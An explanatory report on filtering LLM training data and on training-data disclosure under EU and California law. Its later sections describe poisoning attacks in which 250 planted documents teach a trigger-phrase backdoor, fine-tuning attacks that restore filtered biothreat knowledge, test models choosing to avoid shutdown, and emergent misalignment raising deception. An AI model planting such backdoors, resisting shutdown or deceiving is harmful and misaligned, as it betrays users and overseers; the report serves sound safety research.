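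Only 31% of the deleted pages the team sampled were in groups of largely sexual pages. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The word list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage. The team also sorted pages by dialect, using a classifier trained on tweets. The list had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists on web text.

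The 42% figure calls for some caution because it partly describes pages that aren't written in African American English. Deas and colleagues used the same dialect classifier on C4 and had native speakers check the results. Even among pages that the classifier was at least 90% sure about, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The central finding still holds, because a separate program that detects the dialect's grammatical features showed that all of them became rarer after filtering with the word list.

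The list also missed much of the content it was meant to filter out. The speakers judged 28.9% of the remaining pages with dialect features inappropriate for a chatbot to produce. Many of these pages contained listed words with a changed spelling or a few asterisks.

Classifiers can still remove some groups' language more than others'. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. They compared average scores, which do not show what share of pages each filter would delete in practice. Quality filters can do as much damage as toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined how well a model trained on Dolma, an open collection, predicted queer slang. The model's performance correlated with the scores Dolma's quality filter gave the slang,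 but not significantly with the slang's toxicity scores. This does not establish cause, but it suggests that a team that audits only its toxicity filter may be checking the wrong filter.

A filter's overall false positive rate can hide heavy losses in a single dialect or subject. If a dialect makes up one document in a thousand and the filter wrongly removes 42% of its documents, the overall rate rises by only about 0.04 percentage points. The team has to measure the rate separately for each dialect and subject it cares about.

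### The cost to the model

The most extensive early evidence on how filtering affects a model's performance is now dated. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, on differently filtered data. For one set of models, they filtered C4 with the toxicity classifier Perspective at several thresholds, then tested the models on question answering. Removing the most toxic 2% of documents raised the average score by 0.2%. Removing 14% lowered it by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%.

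Some of the loss may come from having less text, but probably not all of it, because removing the *least* toxic 8% raised the average score by 1.7%. Another possible reason is that filtering out toxic text also removes good writing. Books contained more profanity and sexual material than the other sources the team studied, but also some of the best writing.

Models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. This is a drawback for a public chatbot, since a model that can't recognise a racist remark is less able to avoid agreeing with it. Filtering for quality improved most scores even though it removed data, but the models then produced more toxic text. A developer who uses both kinds of filter should therefore test them together.

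Later results suggest that a filter with a narrow target can do much less harm to a model's general abilities. The filtered models in *Alignment Pretraining* did about as well on general benchmarks as the unfiltered ones, despite the crude word list. Anthropic's weapons filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. Both teams kept the amount of training text the same by replacing the deleted documents with others, which a developer that has already used all its good text can't do.

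### What developers report

Reflection's account of Beam, an open model released in November 2026, is unusually detailed about filtering for quality. The company started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The English pages, excluding technical ones, contained 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut this to 47.0 trillion, simple rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion, less than 7% of the starting amount. Quality filtering on this scale changes the training data far more than a filter that removes one document in a thousand.

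To find the simple rules, Reflection AI had software try out many conditions, such as a minimum length, alone and in pairs. A judge model had already scored a sample of documents for quality. The software rated each rule by

efficiency = (average quality of what the rule keeps − average quality before) / share of text removed.

Deleting text at random has an average efficiency of zero. The team read documents that each leading rule would remove and documents it would keep, then picked one rule, sometimes adjusted its threshold, and applied it. They repeated the search until further rules removed too much text for the improvement they brought. A team could search for rules against toxic text in the same way, using harm scores instead of quality scores.

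By reading the documents, Reflection found that the standard rules many developers apply first would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Beam's final web data on mathematics, code and science. It therefore sorted pages by subject before filtering and gave each subject its own rules. The same approach makes sense for filtering hazardous content, since a threshold that suits forum posts may remove most text about organic chemistry.

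The report covers safety much more briefly. Reflection filtered out sexual material, scrubbed sensitive personal details and removed duplicates partly to reduce memorisation. The section on these filters gives no thresholds, error rates or amounts removed, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

Anthropic published more about filtering for a single hazard, weapons. In a post, Chen and colleagues report that filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The experiment used models trained for the purpose, so readers can't infer from it how Anthropic filters the data for the Claude models it sells.

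A developer should record enough for someone else to rerun the filter: the written definition, the labelled sample, the exact version of each word list and classifier, the thresholds, the number of documents entering and leaving each stage, and the error rates for each group. Google had published the scripts that built C4, so Dodge and colleagues could rebuild the collection without the word list and see which pages it had removed, although just running such scripts cost thousands of dollars.

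## What experiments show about filtering

Error rates measure how much hazardous text a filter leaves behind, but they don't show how a model trained on the remaining text will behave. To find out, researchers train the same kind of model several times on different versions of the data. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip used for AI training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Most teams therefore use models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading public chatbots.

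### Removing knowledge of biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, the team deleted the roughly 8% of documents flagged by its list of biology terms, then repeated some of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same amount.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice quiz on fairly harmless background knowledge related to biological threats. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this quiz, when guessing should score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

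Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. However, the models tested were fairly weak and had no chat training, so filtering could still cause a small loss in a commercial chatbot that these tests would not have detected.

Filtering is most useful for a model with open weights, because anyone can download and fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 24,453 documents about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking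 but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

The 300 million tokens used for fine-tuning amount to only about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips. The team concedes that anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can probably run thousands. It expects good data to be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and quizzes cost more than $200,000. Filtering an open model's training data therefore makes misuse more expensive, but a well-funded group could still afford it.

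*DETER* reports a way to further increase the fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, the researchers adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model of 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), even a perfect filter, which keeps the removed documents from influencing the parameters, does not determine how quickly the model could learn the subject later.

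Filtering also fails when the information is in the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because the rest of their training had taught them to read and the answer was in the text. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

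A public chatbot that searches the web is much like a model that has been given the abstract. The team points out that the user could run the same search, so the chatbot may add little. That is less reassuring if the chatbot can explain papers that the user could not follow. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the weakness by giving vetted researchers a database on the removed subject and withholding it from everyone else.

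### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, even if the page is about hydroponics and only one sentence mentions food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed only the offending words. They had reason to think small fragments matter, since GPT-2 had picked up some French from stray quotations in English pages.

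Using a three-step method, researchers treated medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology.

1. **Label a sample.** A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The researchers kept 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. This way, the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
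2. **Train a cheap classifier.** Running the autoencoder on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they trained a classifier of 224 million parameters on the labelled sample. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.
3. **Filter the tokens.** In the milder version, the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not teach it to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces them.

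Experiments on models of 521 million parameters compared filtering tokens with filtering documents, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured effectiveness by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it would need about a thirtieth of the computing power used to train the filtered model if documents were filtered, and less than a seven-thousandth if tokens were removed. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answered that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced their scores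 in biology but not in other subjects.

The figure of 7,000 does not measure the effort an attacker would need. To restore the largest model's medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two teams used different subjects and tests. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the ability.

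A chatbot should still be able to decline questions about a removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the token-filtered model can't easily tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not let it discuss one and refuse the other.

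These trends may not continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

### Toxic text and easier correction

Filtering out rude and hateful text has a drawback that did not appear in the experiments on biology. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 and posts from 4chan's /pol/, the board that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and increased the share of 4chan text from zero to 25% in steps of five points, so a shortage of clean text could not explain any difference between the models.

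The team then tried four ways of correcting the models: a written instruction to be respectful, two common kinds of fine-tuning, and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. For steering, they found the 30 components whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity in the harmless direction. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

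| Correction | Trained without 4chan | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction then left it less toxic than the model trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues think that training on plenty of toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more separately from other ideas, so a correction can target it more precisely. Their explanation is supported by the fact that simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan. It also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on heavily filtered data are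 worse at recognising toxicity.

The score of 2.6 is less useful than it looks, because strong steering badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, raising its average prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the error only to 2.65. The model trained without 4chan needed medium steering to get its toxicity down to 28.3, and its error rose to 2.72. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than this and had a lower prediction error.

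With fine-tuning on example answers, a standard step for chatbots, the 4chan model had an advantage of less than two points. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. The team says developers would have to experiment to find the right share for their own models. C4 is also unusually clean, because Google had already used its word list to remove pages. An ordinary web crawl already contains more abuse, so the experiment is stronger evidence against deleting all toxic text than for adding more.

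### Keeping harmful text but explaining it

A developer can also rewrite harmful pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, trained models on several datasets, and measured how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

The models were tested for compliance with harmful requests after safety fine-tuning, and again after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Immediately after the safety fine-tuning, all the models looked safe, with compliance near zero. The mathematics contained nothing harmful, but training on it undid much of the safety training in models with ordinary pretraining.

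The model trained on all the web pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training only on pages with a score of 0 *raised* this to 43.8%. The researchers then added new material in stages:

- Rewritten versions of the mildly harmful pages lowered compliance to 33.6%. For example, the caption of a postcard showing lynchings in Duluth in 1920 became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
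- Dialogues based on the worst pages, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, lowered it to 25.1%.
- Articles that turned those refusals into moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

In another experiment, the team scattered a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining, and compliance fell to about 8%. Introducing the tag only in fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%. The tag can also guide the model's writing, through a search procedure that compares several possible continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

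A filter that keeps only pages with a score of 0 is very strict, since it discards mildly sensitive pages along with vicious ones. The result therefore does not show that removing just the worst pages would make a model less safe. The later improvements came from new text that other models had written, so a developer can't get them by filtering alone.

It may be better to introduce this material partway through training than at the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe pages and added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the material was added at 20% or 60%, and least safe when it was never added. After fine-tuning on mathematics,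 the 20% start was the safest. However, when the chatbot used the tags to choose its words, introducing them at the beginning worked best.

Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may learn about harm more deeply once it knows the basics of language, while longer training strengthens the link between the tag and harmful text. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, but the amount alone can't explain the results, because more material did not consistently make the models safer. General ability barely changed, with an average score of 37.2% when the material was introduced at the start of pretraining and 36.1% without it. To choose the best starting point, a developer would have to decide before pretraining begins how the chatbot will generate its replies.

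### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering worked well against biological knowledge, but strict filtering made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, and doesn't depend on rare facts. For example, a model trained only on polite text still has the vocabulary to write an insult.

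When researchers attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and a series of bad examples in the prompt could bring out harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Filtering can affect propensities. Before any correction, Li's model trained without 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained with it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect more directly by removing most discussion of AI from the training data, then giving models a choice between a good and a bad action in imagined situations, such as cooperating with a shutdown or avoiding it. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained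 on filtered data. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Fine-tuning weakened the effects of the pretraining data but did not erase them. Adding stories about AI systems that behave well had a larger effect than filtering, though the stories made up only about 1% of the training data. They cut the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After fine-tuning, and with a system prompt for helpful and harmless behaviour, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. A third model, trained on extra stories about AI misbehaving, was worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal with toxic text.

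The evidence therefore only partly supports the explanation. Filtering can weaken a bad habit, and what a model reads in pretraining can still affect its behaviour after fine-tuning. But *Alignment Pretraining* and Maini and colleagues both found that adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. A developer has good reason to remove weapons knowledge from the data before training, and to deal with rudeness mainly through examples of better behaviour.

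The comparison is indirect because the teams used models of different sizes and measured different things. A better test would remove both a dangerous subject and a bad habit from the same training data, then try to restore each with the same amount of fine-tuning. The distinction between subjects and habits also gives little guidance on computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved the question of whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

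### A few hundred planted documents

All these filters target text that people wrote for their own purposes, but an attacker can also publish pages in the hope that a developer will collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how many such pages an attack would need. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

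The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same pattern held in fine-tuning that taught a model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

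A developer can't assume that planted text is harmless just because it makes up a tiny percentage of the collection. If a billion documents include 250 planted ones, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance of containing any. If an attacker plants 25,000, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 250. A toxicity filter might catch a much smaller share, because planted text need not be rude. A quality filter would probably catch pages of gibberish, but an attacker with another aim could write normal prose.

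Li and colleagues added roughly two billion tokens of 4chan to raise their model's toxicity score by eight points, while the 250 documents planted by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens. The Souly result therefore does not mean that 250 rude pages will make a chatbot rude. A trigger is probably easier to teach than general rudeness because it is so rare that nothing else in the training data counteracts it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive realistic safety fine-tuning. In a related experiment where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

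### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Careful filtering before pretraining can't protect a model from bad data in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task worsens a model's behaviour more broadly. Betley and colleagues saw such answers about 50% of the time with the newer GPT-4.1, but hardly ever with weaker models. They also produced the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on earlier safety training.

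Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause broad misalignment, as insecure code can. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, with subtler errors. Both caused broad misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more. A filter for toxic language would miss both kinds, so someone who knows the subject has to check whether the fine-tuning answers are correct.

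The context of an example also matters. The same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code. Similarly, in *Safety Pretraining*, harmful material did less damage once the surrounding text explained it.

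The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer using a standard safety test that only counts refusals could easily miss the problem. The effect also varies from model to model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where the largest increase was in deception, at 23 percentage points. In open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, the results were uneven, and models that had behaved better beforehand tended to deteriorate more. A developer should therefore test its own model after each round of fine-tuning and include ordinary questions unrelated to the new examples.

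## Documenting the training data

Users of a chatbot can't see which sources its developer chose or what a filter removed, so someone has to record both. Engineers need the record to trace problems. OpenAI, for example, went back through its datasets and traced ChatGPT's references to goblins to a reward signal. Outsiders need the record to judge a model's risks before they build on it. A company that runs another developer's model has to check whether the training was lawful, which is hard to do without knowing where the data came from. People whose words or pictures are in the data need the record to object, ask for deletion or sue.

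Readers of training data documentation want different amounts of detail. An engineer wants exact files, versions and thresholds. A company choosing a model wants sources and proportions, and a novelist wants to know whether the data includes a particular book. Much of the debate over disclosure laws concerns which of these readers the laws should serve.

### Datasheets and model cards

The practice borrows from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset should answer a list of questions that roughly follows the order of the work:

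- Why did they make the dataset, and who paid for it?
- What does it contain, what is missing, and does any of it insult or identify people?
- How did they collect it, and did the people in it know and agree?
- What did they clean, label or remove, and did they keep the raw data?
- What should nobody use it for?
- Who may have it, and under what licence?
- Who corrects mistakes and handles requests for removal?

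Scatter Lab would have struggled with the third question, since half the people in its KakaoTalk conversations had agreed to nothing.

A model card describes a finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the model's makers, its intended and unsuitable uses, and the data used to train and test it. It also gives test results separately for different groups of people. One of the paper's two worked examples was the toxicity classifier Perspective. The separate results showed that an early version did much worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "homosexual", a problem that an average would have hidden. A later version had largely closed the gap.

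Both kinds of document were voluntary, and many developers skipped them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a survey of Hugging Face that found cards for only 44.2% of the models there and little agreement on what a card should contain. The largest developers publish cards, but the section on training data is usually short. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 card, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party material, paid work, users' data and text produced at Anthropic.

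### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission released the form for this summary on 24 July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form is a six-page Word document in three parts.

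The first part covers general information. The developer names itself and the model, states whether the model is a modified version of an earlier one, and lists the types of data, such as text or images, with a rough size for each. Text has three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard, who collects these summaries on a personal blog, compared 11 of them and found that the developers of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all chose the same range for text.

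The second part lists the sources: public datasets, private data from other companies, pages the developer crawled, users' data, synthetic text and anything else. The questions about crawling are the most detailed. The developer has to name its crawler, explain its purpose and behavior, and list the top 10% of the domains it crawled by amount of content. Small companies may list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

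Such a list would reveal some hateful sources and miss others. In 2023 *The Washington Post* ranked about 10 million websites by how much text they had contributed to C4, the cleaned copy of Common Crawl that Dodge and colleagues audited. The white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked about 27,500th and 4chan about 4.3 millionth, so a list of the top million would have included Stormfront but not 4chan. A developer that downloads Common Crawl can also easily avoid naming any websites by entering it as a public dataset.

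In the third part, on processing, the developer explains how it respects copyright holders who have opted out of data mining and how it removes illegal content. The form has no dedicated question about lawful but abusive text. A developer that removed 42% of the pages in one dialect while filtering out insults could fill in the whole form correctly without mentioning it.

That is partly by design. The Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can use their rights without the developer revealing its methods. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

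The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) both go through the topics that a developer's summary must address:

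1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in ranges if necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
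9. what cleaning or processing the developer did, and why
10. when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets in development
12. whether it used synthetic data

The ninth topic is broader than anything in the EU's third part, since it covers filters for insults as well as filters for illegal files. Several of the other topics need only a yes or no. The law doesn't define how detailed its "high-level summary" has to be. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

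A developer must update its summary whenever it substantially changes a system, which can include retraining or fine-tuning it. This rule makes sense for chatbots, because a few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a chatbot's behaviour more than a new web crawl can.

### One summary against both laws

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model follows the EU template. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, graded the summary and published its notes under the title *Claude Opus 5*. The table lists the questions in each law alongside Anthropic's wording and the lab's notes.

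| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 | Anthropic's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets | Sources or owners | Names only Common Crawl |
| Crawling | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, and the main domains | No separate question | Describes ClaudeBot properly, but not what it collected |
| Users' data | Which services supplied it | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information | Does not list the services |
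| Synthetic text | Which models wrote it | Whether the developer used any | Does not list the models |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether any data is protected, bought or licensed | ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt "where appropriate" |

The same document would do better under California's rules, which cover whether a developer used synthetic data but not which model generated it. A website owner can use the crawler's name to block it, but the document doesn't help someone who suspects that the training data included an abusive forum to check.

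OpenAI's Californian summary is even less specific. According to Popular AI, it groups the data for all the company's systems into a few broad sources and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. Readers can't use it to compare OpenAI's models. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra is about one model, though it also covers all later releases of that model.

### From five summaries to eighty

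Blankvoort and colleagues assess the quality of such summaries by dividing the template into 242 measures, such as whether a summary gives the company's name and whether it gives a way to contact the company. They score each measure 1, 0.5 or 0, give more weight to important ones such as details of the data sources, and average the results into grades for transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

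By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, an extensive search had found five summaries. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the six companies the team checked first.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
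| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

It was doubtful whether Microsoft had published a summary under the Act. The model's repository contained a file that resembled the template but was not labeled as such a summary. Microsoft answered a question in the file about whether public data was used in training by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

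I wouldn't read much into small differences between these grades.

One person scored each summary and a second reviewed the scores with the first, so their lack of recorded disagreement doesn't show that independent graders would agree. A high grade also doesn't establish that a summary is true. Bria AI did well partly because it trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires little information. Still, the gap between the grades for Apertus and Phi-4 is far too large to come from a grader's personal judgment, and the Apertus summary shows that a developer can fill in the template properly.

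The large developers did publish once enforcement was close. On 7 August 2026, five days after it began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. The lab's running tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, of which it has graded 64. All six of the companies missing in January are on it:

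| Developer | Example | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

Small developers of open models still get most of the best grades. Pleias has an A+ for both. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't appear to have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. That list is preliminary. GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary, and if Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI may not need to publish a separate one for Sol.

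The lab's complaints in August were specific. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained at the time. Mistral had not identified its crawler, so website owners can't block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it did. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child abuse images.

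A single model's scores can vary a lot by subject. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's summary 71% for usefulness on synthetic data and 24% on crawled data. Most outsiders would check the crawled data first, whether they were looking for their own writing or for a hateful forum.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on what they disclose about training data and other subjects, including computing power, labour and the effects of a model after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Those scores predate the large developers' EU summaries, so companies may score better on data now.

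### Whether disclosure laws can work

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that more summaries, or better ones, would still leave most of the laws' aims unmet, and describes three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to publish. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of the data from access to it. Access can mean being able to check whether a particular document is in the collection, see a sample, or get the whole collection. Both laws require only descriptions. If the aim is to let people protect their personal information, they need to know whether the data includes theirs, and they can't learn that from a statement that it includes some personal information.

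Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because it is difficult to check what a company writes. A model can memorise a passage and never repeat it, so questioning the chatbot won't reliably show whether a book was in the training data, let alone whether its author consented. Shen and colleagues expect that exposing a false statement may take a complaint from someone who knows it is false, such as a data worker or a vendor. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the data itself but can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific panel.

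Finally, there is an impact gap, because publishing information does not necessarily change what anyone does. Shen and colleagues compare the summaries to nutrition labels and cite older research on mandatory disclosure, which found that most people neither understand nor use the information they are given. A company can also gain a reputation for openness without changing its practices.

A user whose question about a street festival drew an insult might look up the chatbot's training-data summary to find out why. The summary lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed material, users' conversations and synthetic text. Other chatbots' summaries list much the same sources, so the list can't explain why this chatbot insulted people and the others didn't.

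If the insult came from a post the chatbot had just retrieved, or from a line in the system prompt, the summary would not mention it, because both laws deal with the data used to develop a system. If it came from fine-tuning on insecure code, the summary might accurately list that data as "programming exercises". She also can't search a commercial chatbot's training data the way she could search OLMo's. She needs a record of the prompt, the fetched posts and the model version behind her particular reply, which neither law requires.

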